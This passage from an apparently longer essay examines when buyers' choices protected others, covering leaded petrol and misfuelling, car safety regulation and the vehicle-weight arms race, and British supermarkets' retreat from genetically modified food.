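The US Surgeon General held a conference on the fuel on 20 May 1925. An Ethyl executive called the additive an apparent "gift of God" because it would make the country's oil go further. Henderson and other critics wanted the companies to show that it was safe before selling any more. The Surgeon General appointed an expert committee, which examined 252 men in Ohio, many of them drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, as long as the fuel was properly regulated. But it warned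 that longer exposure might cause harm that a short study could not detect, and urged the government to pay for further research. Ethyl went back on sale that year, and the government did not fund the research.

Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, show that scientists, officials and company leaders were already arguing in the 1920s about the danger leaded petrol posed to the public. They also found that officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the hazard to protect the growing car and petrochemical industries.

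### The companies that paid for the research

For the next four decades, companies with an interest in lead paid for most of the American research on its safety. The leading expert was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, who ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati from 1930 to 1965. Kehoe found lead even in people with no unusual exposure. He argued that the human body had always contained some, that it could get rid of what it took in, and that lead did no harm below a certain level. He also held that critics should prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

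Kehoe could reach a reassuring answer without falsifying anything, because he looked mainly for the symptoms of outright poisoning, which most people did not have. Subtler damage is hard to find unless researchers can compare exposed people with unexposed ones, and by then almost everybody was exposed. The missing evidence counted in the companies' favour, although they could most easily have paid someone to look for it. *Ethyl lead gas history* argues that the industry funded sympathetic scientists as guardians of the standards for judging lead's effects on health, and that 50 years passed before any challenge had much influence.

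The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had used lead to work out the age of the Earth, and stray lead kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he published a comparison of the lead that people took in from modern food, air and water with the much smaller amount they would have taken in from natural sources. He estimated that a typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount, so the level Kehoe called "normal" was usual only because the country was polluted.

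Patterson had shown that people were contaminated with lead, but not that typical amounts made them ill, and many health experts with no ties to the industry remained doubtful. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, most of them thought in the early 1970s that the main danger to children was old lead paint. Some feared that a campaign against leaded petrol would draw money and attention away from the paint.

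As researchers looked for milder effects, US authorities lowered the blood lead level they considered excessive in a child. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* gives that level as 60 micrograms per decilitre before 1970, 40 from 1971, 30 from 1978, 25 from 1985 and 10 from 1991.

### Why carmakers turned against lead

Concern about other pollutants did more to bring unleaded petrol to petrol stations than concern about lead. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut exhaust emissions sharply, and most fitted catalytic converters, starting with 1975 models. A converter passes the exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into less harmful gases. Lead coats the metals and stops them working, so these cars needed unleaded petrol.

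GM, which had helped create Ethyl but sold its share in 1962, now needed drivers to be able to buy unleaded petrol. The EPA required larger filling stations to sell it, and in 1973 also began to limit lead in petrol on health grounds. Ethyl and other companies sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the limits in 1976.

### Drivers who put leaded petrol in unleaded cars

Some drivers of the new cars kept buying leaded petrol, a practice regulators called misfuelling. Cars with converters had a restrictor in the fuel inlet that only the narrower nozzle of an unleaded pump would fit. Owners removed or damaged the restrictor, or poured leaded petrol in through a funnel. Federal law prohibited filling stations from misfuelling cars but did not apply to people who misfuelled their own.

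In the EPA's 1982 survey, 13.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, and 15.5% were in 1983. Schwartz and colleagues report that the rate rose with a car's age, from 1.6% among 1984 models to 9% among 1980 models and nearly 26% among 1975 models. They think the true rates were higher, since owners could refuse an inspection and in some areas up to 44% did.

Other counts from the time were similar. The Christian Science Monitor (1983) reported an oil newsletter's estimate that about one motorist in six misfuelled. *Patterns of Vehicle Misfueling in 1981 and 1982* (1984), which used the petrol diaries of 5,000 families, described the problem as widespread. An EPA survey of 4,426 vehicles in 14 cities put the rate at 14%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985). *Vehicle misfueling in California* found that misfuelling was more than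 twice as common at self-service stations as at stations where an attendant filled the tank. Drivers in that study said they misfuelled because of price, engine performance (including pinging) or because they couldn't find unleaded petrol.

Leaded petrol cost about seven cents a gallon less than unleaded. The owner of a car that covered 10,000 miles a year at 16 miles to the gallon would burn 625 gallons and save about $44. Schwartz and colleagues estimate that lead added about $17 to a year's maintenance, which left a net saving of about $27. But leaded petrol also disabled the car's catalytic converter, which protected everyone else from its exhaust. In cars built after 1981, a ruined converter roughly doubled emissions of nitrogen oxides, quadrupled carbon monoxide and multiplied unburned fuel by six.

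The saving came mainly from how stations set their prices. Leaded petrol was less than two cents a gallon cheaper to make, a difference of under $13 a year for the same car. If pump prices had followed the cost of manufacture, most misfuellers would have lost money. To explain the larger gap at the pump, Schwartz and colleagues suggest that stations may have advertised leaded petrol at a very low price to attract passing drivers, or taken a smaller profit on it because its buyers were more sensitive to price. In either case, competition for customers made the more harmful fuel look like a better bargain than it was.

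Misfuelling is good evidence about consumer choice because these drivers had the safer product available, often at the next pump, and their cars were labelled as requiring it. But it does not prove that they were indifferent to their neighbours. A driver could know that leaded petrol was wrong for the car without knowing that it raised the level of lead in children's blood. About five in six owners did buy unleaded petrol. Some of them may have cared about clean air, but the restrictor, the label and the fear of damaging the car also discouraged them from using leaded petrol.

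Enforcement seems to have made a difference. In 1982 the rate was 6.2% in areas that regularly tested cars' emissions and 15.1% elsewhere, though the gap narrowed the following year. The areas may also have differed in other ways.

### How regulators removed lead from petrol

Misfuelling was the main reason lead use did not fall as fast as the EPA had projected in 1982. That year the agency limited leaded petrol to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon, and Environmental Law Reporter (1983) records that a court found substantial evidence for the limit. By 1984 the agency wanted a much stricter limit.

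The EPA considered educating drivers instead, but Schwartz and colleagues doubted that this would accomplish much, because most drivers would still save money by buying leaded petrol. Inspecting every car that needed unleaded would have cost about $650 million a year and would not have affected older cars, which could legally use leaded petrol and accounted for about 85% of its sales. The EPA therefore cut the lead limit to 0.50 grams in July 1985 and 0.10 grams in January 1986. With so little lead, refiners had to raise the octane of leaded petrol by other means, which made it more expensive to produce than regular unleaded. The rule still relied on drivers to respond to price, and Schwartz and colleagues assumed that the higher production cost would reduce misfuelling by 80%.

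They expected the rule to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and to bring benefits worth about $1.9 billion, even without counting any effect of lead on adults' blood pressure, which was then a new finding. The US completely banned leaded petrol for motor vehicles from the start of 1996, when EPA (1996) removed regulations that the ban had made unnecessary.

Many poorer countries took longer. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when UNEP and its partners began a campaign against it. The campaign helped governments with technical advice, public blood testing and refinery upgrades, but local oil dealers and lead producers resisted it. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021. UNEP cites an estimate that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.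 Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* calls for action on it.

### How much harm the lead did

Most American children had absorbed a significant amount of lead by the time regulators acted. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of children aged six months to five years had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. In 2015, US health authorities considered that level a reason for concern.

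McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many Americans alive in 2015 had been above that level as young children. For 1976 onwards, they used blood samples from 11,616 children in national health surveys. Earlier years had no comparable national data, so they worked out how children's blood lead had varied with the country's use of leaded petrol between 1976 and 1993. They then used petrol records to estimate blood lead for each year back to 1940.

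"Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood" estimates that about 170 million people, just over half the population, had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children, and that 4.7 million had more than 30. It also estimates that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points each and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970.

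The 170 million figure is less certain than its margin of error, 2.8 million either way, suggests. That is an 80% margin, which is narrower than the 95% margin researchers usually report. The figures for the most heavily exposed generation also come largely from the petrol model rather than blood samples. The model fits the later years well but could be wrong for the 1940s, when there were fewer cars and plenty of lead paint.

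The estimate of total IQ loss also depends on an assumption about how much a given amount of lead lowers IQ. McFarland and colleagues took this from the pooled analysis in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, which found no safe threshold. A critic objected that, among the least exposed children, only one of four measures of lead showed a significant link with IQ. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had decided in advance to focus on whichever measure was most strongly linked with IQ, which was the level of lead in the blood at about the time of the IQ test. McFarland and colleagues applied the result to blood levels between the ages of one and five, which are often higher than at school age, so they may have overstated the loss.

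Their total also includes lead from paint, pipes and food cans. Schwartz and colleagues estimate that petrol supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s. Removing that half would not have halved the IQ loss, because the first few micrograms do the most damage. The share due to petrol is therefore uncertain, but even a fairly small share of 824 million IQ points would be an enormous harm to people who were too young to buy petrol.

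### Whether lead was the best option at the time

The companies defended lead on the grounds that nothing else would do the job, and this defence has some force. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, still described lead in 1985 as the most effective antiknock compound ever found. Lead allowed engines to use higher compression, and in the early 1920s many people feared that the US would soon run short of oil. The best-known alternative was ethanol, which has a high octane rating. A refiner needed only a few grams of lead per gallon, whereas ethanol had to make up a tenth of the fuel or more. Ethanol was also more expensive, and a blend could separate if water got into it.

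These were reasons to prefer lead, but it was not the only choice. *Ethyl lead gas history* concludes that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative. Their own researchers knew that alcohol was one. In October 1921, two months before the discovery in Dayton, GM's Thomas Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a high-compression car running on a blend with 30% alcohol. Drivers in France and Britain bought ethanol blends between the wars, and in 1927 the American company Sun Oil began selling a high-octane unleaded petrol made by better refining. GM also had a commercial reason to prefer lead, because it held a patent on using tetraethyl lead in fuel and could not control ethanol in the same way.

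The alternatives had risks too. Refiners could raise octane with benzene, for example, but benzene causes leukaemia. Nobody in 1925 could have known how much harm small amounts of lead would do to children. It would have been reasonable to think lead was worth trying, but much less reasonable to sell it everywhere without the independent research the Surgeon General's committee had asked for.

By the 1980s the case for leaded petrol was very weak. Going without lead cost refiners less than two cents a gallon, and drivers recovered that in lower maintenance costs. The cost to refiners was probably higher in the 1920s, before decades of improvement in refining. Some still argued that older engines needed lead to protect their valves. Schwartz and colleagues report that the US Army tested this in the mid-1970s by running many kinds of vehicles and machines, from motorcycles to heavy trucks and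 generators, on unleaded petrol. It detected no increase in valve problems, and by 1976 all the armed services were using unleaded petrol wherever they could get it.

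## Cars, where buyers' safety and other people's safety came apart

Car buyers had a much stronger reason to demand safety than buyers of leaded petrol did, because a car without seat belts mostly endangers its driver and passengers, while leaded petrol mostly harmed other people. In 1956 a fair number of car buyers did demand safety, but American carmakers concluded that they hadn't. Buyers later learned more about how cars performed in crashes, and many paid for better protection. But one way to get protection is to buy a heavier car, which is more dangerous to the people it hits.

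### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

Researchers at Cornell University reported in 1954 that people thrown out of a car in a crash were more than twice as likely to suffer a significant injury as those who stayed inside. Many drivers had believed that being thrown clear would save them. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, describes how Ford followed up this research by comparing 81 crashed cars that had seat belts with 81 similar ones that didn't. Ford found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%.

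Ford gave all its 1956 models stronger door latches, a steering wheel that collapsed slowly under a driver's chest, and a mirror less likely to shed broken glass. Buyers could add lap belts and a padded dashboard for $25, or the padding alone for $16. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to nearly $22 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

The campaign lasted only a few months. Chevrolet, GM's biggest brand, pulled ahead in sales at the end of December 1955, and in late January Ford's managers told their publicists to return to styling and performance. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, the Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements.

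Ronan argues that this was wrong. Ford reported that 45% of its 1956 cars shipped with the padding and that one buyer in seven ordered belts, though the figure for belts was 11.2% in another count. By comparison, 25% of buyers had ordered Ford's automatic transmission in its first year, 6% tinted glass and 4% power steering. More buyers might have ordered belts if Ford had been able to supply them. Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month.

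The whole industry sold fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Some Ford officials believed that the safety campaign had sold 200,000 extra cars that year. That is only their guess, but the market shares don't suggest that talking about safety drove buyers away.

GM may have had more to do with the retreat than customers did. Ronan repeats a claim by Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic, that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because they thought advertisements about crashes would put people off cars in general. With half the market, GM had the most to lose if that happened. It had already opposed seat belts. In 1955 an industry committee with a GM chairman concluded that they were "not essential for safe driving", but Ford and Chrysler refused to accept its report.

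Ronan's case also has limits. At least six in seven Ford buyers did not order belts, and some who did may not have worn them. Nash, a smaller carmaker, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. Ronan suggests that the ten-year delay after Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths, but that figure relies on Ford's forecast of what would happen if everyone adopted belts. Arnould and Grabowski (1981) estimate in *Auto Safety Regulation* that less than 20% of car occupants wore belts, long after belts had become standard equipment. A longer campaign would probably have saved many lives, but far fewer than 200,000.

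Buyers who wanted belts also had no way to tell good ones from bad. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands early in 1956, and 26 failed. Buckles broke and stitching tore. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as options on their own cars.

### Nader's book and the 1966 Act

Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. He argued that carmakers knew how to make crashes more survivable but spent their money on styling and horsepower. His most famous example was the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension, he said, could make drivers lose control. GM hired private detectives to look into his life, and in March 1966 its president apologised to him in front of a Senate subcommittee. The scandal made Nader famous and helped the case for a federal law. (Government tests later found that the Corvair handled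 about as well as similar cars of its time, so his best-known example was weaker than his general argument.)

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. Until then, carmakers had decided for themselves how much protection to offer, subject to a few state laws. The Act required the federal government to set minimum standards for every new car and manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists features that became compulsory in the mid to late 1960s: seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel.

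Ford had sold two of these as options in 1956. Once they were compulsory, buyers could no longer decline them, and a carmaker could fit them without worrying that a competitor would leave them out and spend the money on chrome. While persuading his colleagues to approve the safety campaign, McNamara had warned that the government would soon step in if the industry did not act.

It is hard to say how many lives the Act saved. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) calculate that the US rate of car deaths fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. The Act came about halfway through that decline, and roads and policing were improving as well.

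### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman thought the new rules had saved no lives on balance. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding he said he was most confident in, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

Peltzman's explanation starts from the fact that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely. A seat belt or padded dashboard makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so driving fast becomes less risky for her, and she may drive faster. She could use all the extra protection to be safer, all of it to save time, or some for each, and economic theory cannot predict which. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he judged the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

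Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but she feels safer and so crashes 20% more often. Her own risk of dying still falls by 40%, since half of 120% is 60%. But the danger she poses to pedestrians, who have no belt, rises by 20%. Peltzman believed that something like this had happened across the country. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) summarises his claim as being that extra deaths outside the car offset the lives saved inside it. Robertson noted that several other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths.

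Later studies mostly support a weaker version of Peltzman's idea. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risks, but that the protection from the safety devices appeared to far outweigh them. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the rules had reduced deaths, with little or no sign of riskier driving.

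Those studies mostly used national or regional totals, which cannot show whether the people who got the devices were the ones who changed how they drove. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Cautious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes. After allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But they did not observe speed. Also, only 32 of the 646 accidents in their original sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

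Peltzman later called his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work". He told Chicago Booth Review, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that his critics accept that drivers respond to protection but disagree with him about how much, and that he had never opposed wearing seat belts. Studies since 1975 give little reason to think that drivers cancelled out the benefit of the 1960s rules, but even a partial response moves some of the danger from the people in the car to the people outside it.

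### Crash tests and the demand for airbags

Every new car must meet the same minimum safety standards, so meeting them doesn't show buyers which car is safest. In 1979 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that enforces the standards, began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, 5 miles an hour faster than its legal standard required, and publishing the results. Sensors in a dummy's head measure the forces on it, and engineers convert the measurements into a score called the Head Injury Criterion. A score of 700 corresponds to about a 5% chance of severe brain injury.

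Few car buyers could learn much from such a number, so in the 1990s NHTSA replaced it with a rating of one to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began publishing its own crash ratings in 1995. Shoppers could now compare cars on crash safety, which they had no way of judging for themselves, and carmakers began to advertise their stars. By the late 2000s, new cars in the US had to display the government's ratings on the price label.

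Published ratings can also hurt sales. In 1997 the Rover 100, a small British car, received a single star in one of the first rounds of tests by a new European programme, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. But the design was old, and Rover would have had to replace it soon anyway.

Airbags give better evidence that buyers will pay for safety. GM had planned to build up to a million cars with airbags for 1974 and 1975, but built only about 10,000 over three model years and blamed weak demand. Its officials later acknowledged that the company had failed to promote them. By 1992, 12% of the vehicles in Winston and colleagues' sample had airbags, and by 1996, 32% did. The government did not require them in all new cars until the 1998 model year.

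*Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) attributes this growth to carmakers offering airbags because buyers were willing to pay for them. Buyers became more willing as news of crashes spread through the media and among friends. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* describes the sort of crash people heard about. In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons collided on a hilltop in Virginia at a combined speed of 70 miles an hour. One driver was not wearing a seat belt, but both cars had airbags, and both drivers walked away with minor injuries.

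Mannering and Winston credit this kind of experience, and they doubt the value of safety regulation and of information campaigns that do not draw on such experience. So their study is evidence that information can create demand for safety, but not that crash-test ratings created the demand for airbags. They may also underrate regulation. From the late 1980s, US carmakers had to fit either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. Many buyers disliked automatic belts, so the rule gave carmakers another reason to offer airbags.

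Buyers also get only the protection that somebody measures. In 2012 the insurers' institute introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that corner. Four years later the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Carmakers had designed for the test, as cigarette makers did for the smoking machine that measured tar, though the crash test is far better because a car that protects a dummy usually protects a person too.

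### The danger of being hit by a heavier car

When two cars collide head-on, the lighter one stops suddenly or gets pushed backwards, while the heavier one slows down less abruptly, so the people inside it are hurt less. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) estimates that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40 to 50%.

An earlier version of the study, *Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011), explains how they reached this estimate. They collected police reports of crashes in eight US states and used each vehicle's identification number to look up its weight. This gave them data on 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle crashes. They then compared crashes in which cars of the same weight were struck by cars of different weights, allowing for the drivers' age and sex, seat belts, weather, time and place. An extra 1,000 pounds in the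 other vehicle was associated with 110 more fatal outcomes per 100,000 crashes, an increase of 47%.

Anderson and Auffhammer tested whether heavy cars seem more dangerous only because the people who choose them drive more aggressively. If so, crashes between two heavy cars should be deadlier than crashes between two light ones. In a sample of more than half a million vehicles in crashes where the two weights were within 200 pounds of each other, they found no clear difference. They also found an increase of 58% when they looked at models that gained weight in a redesign, and 46% when they looked at the added weight of passengers.

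Suppose Ann and Ben each own a 3,000-pound car and that, if they collide, the chance of a death in each car is 230 in 100,000, the average in the sample. According to the estimates, if Ann's car were 1,000 pounds heavier, the chance of a death would fall by 97 in 100,000 in her car and rise by 110 in 100,000 in Ben's.

| Deaths per 100,000 crashes | Ben keeps 3,000 pounds | Ben buys 4,000 pounds |
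|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps 3,000 pounds** | Ann 230, Ben 230 | Ann 340, Ben 133 |
| **Ann buys 4,000 pounds** | Ann 133, Ben 340 | Ann 243, Ben 243 |

Ann cuts her risk by 97 if she buys the heavier car, whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so both buy one, and each ends up with a risk of 243 instead of 230. The extra 13 is too small to mean much, since weight has no clear effect in crashes between cars of equal weight. But Ann and Ben are certainly no safer, and they have both paid for a bigger car and will pay for more fuel. Anderson and Auffhammer think this wasted money, rather than extra deaths, is the main cost of the race. Ann and Ben might both prefer that nobody could buy the heavier car, just as some people would prefer that nobody could use social media.

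If Ann doesn't buy a heavier car too, her risk rises from 230 to 340 because of what Ben bought. The harm from not joining in grows as more of the cars around her get heavier. The average new vehicle in the US weighed about 4,060 pounds in 1975, 3,228 in 1980, and about 4,060 again by 2005. Families bought heavier vehicles for many reasons, including space and cheap petrol, so the race for safety explains only part of the increase.

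Heavy vehicles may also be dangerous for reasons other than weight. After accounting for weight, being hit by an SUV, pickup or minivan still raised the risk of death by 40% of the average risk. Stiff frames and high bumpers could explain this, but Anderson and Auffhammer could not rule out that people who buy these vehicles have more violent crashes.

Maheshri and Winston object to the whole method because police reports include only people who crashed, who may differ from people who did not, and don't show whether a heavier car makes a crash more or less likely. The objection matters most for the total number of deaths that weight causes, which would be smaller if heavier cars crashed less often. Anderson and Auffhammer cite evidence that they crash more often, and Peltzman's theory also suggests that well-protected drivers would take more risks. The objection does not undermine the basic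 finding that, once two cars have collided, extra weight in the heavier one leaves the people in the lighter one worse off.

### What public information can and cannot do

A star rating works because the crash-test dummy represents someone the buyer cares about, such as herself or her child. The rating doesn't measure harm to people in the other car. NHTSA's frontal test simulates a collision with a vehicle of similar weight, so a small car and a large pickup can both earn five stars even though the small car would fare much worse if they hit each other. The agency tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles of similar weight.

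Better information about weight could make things worse. If Ann reads the table above, she learns that a heavier car would cut her risk by 97 in 100,000 whatever Ben does. The government could publish a rating of how dangerous each model is to other people, and some buyers would take it into account. But a buyer who acted on it would have to accept more danger to her own family to protect strangers. Pedestrians and cyclists could not reward her for it, though they have a lot at stake. In 2005, road crashes in the US killed 5,864 people who were not in or on a motor vehicle.

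Unlike ratings, liability could in principle make drivers of heavy cars pay for the deaths they cause. Anderson and Auffhammer give two reasons why it mostly doesn't. First, drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and driving a heavy car carefully isn't negligent. Second, even a negligent driver can rarely pay for a death. The Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million, while 44 states required drivers to carry $25,000 or less in cover for each person they injured, and two required none. Insurers therefore have little reason to charge much more to insure a heavy car.

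The 2014 version of the study puts the total cost to other people at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents a gallon on petrol. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so a petrol tax would roughly follow weight and give Ann a reason to choose the lighter car, which no crash rating could do.

Carmakers have sometimes reduced the danger to other people without a law or a tax. In December 2003 they agreed to redesign SUVs and pickups so that their front ends would line up better with those of ordinary cars in a crash. Buyers of these vehicles gained little from the change and had not asked for it, but regulators and safety researchers had publicly criticised the danger to people in smaller cars.

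## Genetically modified food and aerosol sprays, which customers refused

Customers have sometimes refused a product in large enough numbers to change it. In the mid-1970s many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays to protect the ozone layer, and in the late 1990s British shoppers turned against food made from genetically modified crops. Both times, companies began changing their products before any law required it. The sprays did damage the ozone layer, but as far as anyone can now tell, the modified food was not a danger to health.

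### The tomato paste that sold well

Genetic modification means altering an organism's DNA in the laboratory, for example by adding a gene from another species. In the 1980s researchers at the University of Nottingham and the British company Zeneca found a way to suppress a gene that makes tomatoes soften as they ripen. The fruit kept more of its pectin, a natural thickener, so the same crop yielded more paste.

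The supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling the paste in February 1996. No law required a label, but Chemistry World's *Zeneca brought puree from genetically modified tomatoes onto UK supermarket shelves* (1996) reported that the tins would carry a statement about the modified fruit and that the stores would sell ordinary paste alongside. According to Times Higher Education's *A puree genius at his work*, 29p bought 170 grams of the new paste but only 142 grams of the ordinary kind.

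Shoppers had bought 1.6 million tins of the genetically modified tomato paste by the middle of 1998. It made up 60 to 65% of tinned tomato paste that year, according to *Patent Protection and Project Management in the Development of New Crop Varieties* (King and Klotz-Ingram, 2001). Most paste came in other packaging, so the modified paste was perhaps an eighth to a sixth of all tomato paste sold in Britain. Still, many shoppers knew what they were buying and were happy to save a few pence.

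### Soya that shoppers could not avoid

Modified soya and maize arrived with much less explanation. American farmers grew them because they made weeds or insects easier to control, which helped British shoppers only if it lowered food prices. The Independent reported that the farmers refused to separate modified soya from the ordinary crop at harvest, so food processors could not tell the two apart. More than half of supermarket foods contained soya, and shoppers had no way of knowing which kind.

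A European rule required labels on foods containing modified soya or maize from 1 September 1998, according to a minister's answer in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Britain had approved the soya three and a half years earlier.

That August, Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Aberdeen, said in a broadcast that modified potatoes had produced biological effects in rats, and that the process of modification might have caused them. Nobody sold these potatoes, but his claim cast doubt on all modified food. *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (2000) reports that sales of the tomato paste declined dramatically in the autumn, and that later analysis showed that Pusztai's conclusions were wrong. But the British had a recent reason to distrust official reassurance. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe despite "mad cow disease", then admitted in March 1996 that the cattle disease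 had probably given people a fatal brain disease.

### Why the supermarkets gave way

Iceland, a frozen-food chain, banned genetically modified (GM) ingredients from its own-brand food in May 1998. Its website, quoted by Just Food, says it was the first in the world to do so. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's announced the same policy in March 1999. Tesco, the largest chain, held out a little longer because it thought its customers wanted honest labels. The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods* included a verdict on each chain from Friends of the Earth, an environmental campaign group, which described Tesco as "Market leader now left chasing the field".

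Tesco and Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer, gave way on 27 April. Waugh (1999), in *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*, reports that they announced their bans hours after a Cabinet minister had defended modified food to MPs. No law required the bans, and the government would have preferred the companies not to impose them.

It is less clear how many shoppers had asked the supermarkets to remove modified food. Tesco acted after a survey in which one in four customers wanted modified products removed, according to Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999). Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change. When the Lords asked how many, the answer was a rather small percentage, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*, though even fewer had asked for modified food.

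A small minority of customers can change what a shop sells when almost nobody disagrees with them. Suppose 2% of a supermarket's customers would take their whole weekly shop elsewhere to avoid modified soya, and nobody would leave if it disappeared. The supermarket then only has to weigh losing those customers against the cost of changing some recipes. At Tesco, 150 of 20,000 own-brand products contained modified ingredients, and at Waitrose, four of 8,127 did. In Hirschman's terms, the shoppers mostly used voice, and the supermarkets listened because exit would have been so easy.

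Large buyers could also get unmodified crops when individual shoppers could not, because a soya supplier could ignore a worried shopper much more easily than a group of national supermarket chains. Officials had told Iceland that it would be unable to find such crops, according to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance anti-British*. Sainsbury's then formed a consortium to find them, whose members included Marks & Spencer, Carrefour in France and Migros in Switzerland, according to Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999). Greenpeace, another campaign group, agreed to help Tesco do the same.

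The supermarkets were less thorough about what farm animals ate. Houchin's *Sainsbury brand goes GM-free* (1999) reports that when Sainsbury's finished removing modified ingredients in July 1999, it could not guarantee that its meat came from animals fed on unmodified crops. Marks & Spencer did switch to unmodified feed, but Houchin's *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce* (1999) notes that this could raise costs by up to 8% and that the company did not know whether customers would pay. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003*, meat and eggs from animals fed on modified crops need no label. Tesco, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer all stopped requiring unmodified feed for their chickens in 2013, and few shoppers seem to have noticed.

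### Why American farmers planted modified seed anyway

Companies that develop modified seed sell it to farmers, not shoppers, and American farmers adopted it quickly. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans, which survive a weedkiller that kills the plants around them, covered 17% of US soybean acres in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025, according to official figures in UkrAgroConsult's *GE seed use in US sees uptick*. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* reports that modified varieties also make up over 90% of the country's corn and upland cotton now. Most Canadian growers of canola, an oilseed, switched too.

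Many farmers liked a seed that saved them work. But a farmer with doubts would have found it hard to hold out, for a reason the American economist Willard Cochrane described in 1958. The first farmers to adopt a cheaper method still sell at the old price, so they make extra profit. As others copy them, production rises and the price falls until the extra profit is gone. Farmers who have not adopted the method then receive the lower price but still have the old costs. Cochrane called this a treadmill because farmers have to keep adopting new methods just to stay where they are.

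A hypothetical farmer grows 1,000 tonnes of soya a year at a cost of $230 a tonne and sells it for $250 a tonne, earning $20,000. A new seed would cut her costs to $210 a tonne and double her profit, but she doesn't trust it. Her neighbours plant it, and as the total harvest grows, the price falls to $230. They are back to making $20,000, and she makes nothing. Her refusal doesn't keep the price up because one farm is too small to affect it. She is in the same position as the accountants whose competitors adopted AI.

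A farmer who cannot get the land or credit that a new method requires can suffer the same loss without having refused the method. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) uses the treadmill to help explain why Black farmers fell from 14% of US farm operators in 1920 to 4% in 1969. It links the decline to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance.

It is uncertain how fast the treadmill lowered prices for modified crops. King and Klotz-Ingram cite research in which consumers gained almost nothing from modified cotton and soybeans, which would mean prices barely fell. But they also cite a study in which consumers gained substantially more from modified soybeans than farmers and seed companies did. A farmer can also escape the treadmill if somebody will pay extra for the unmodified crop.

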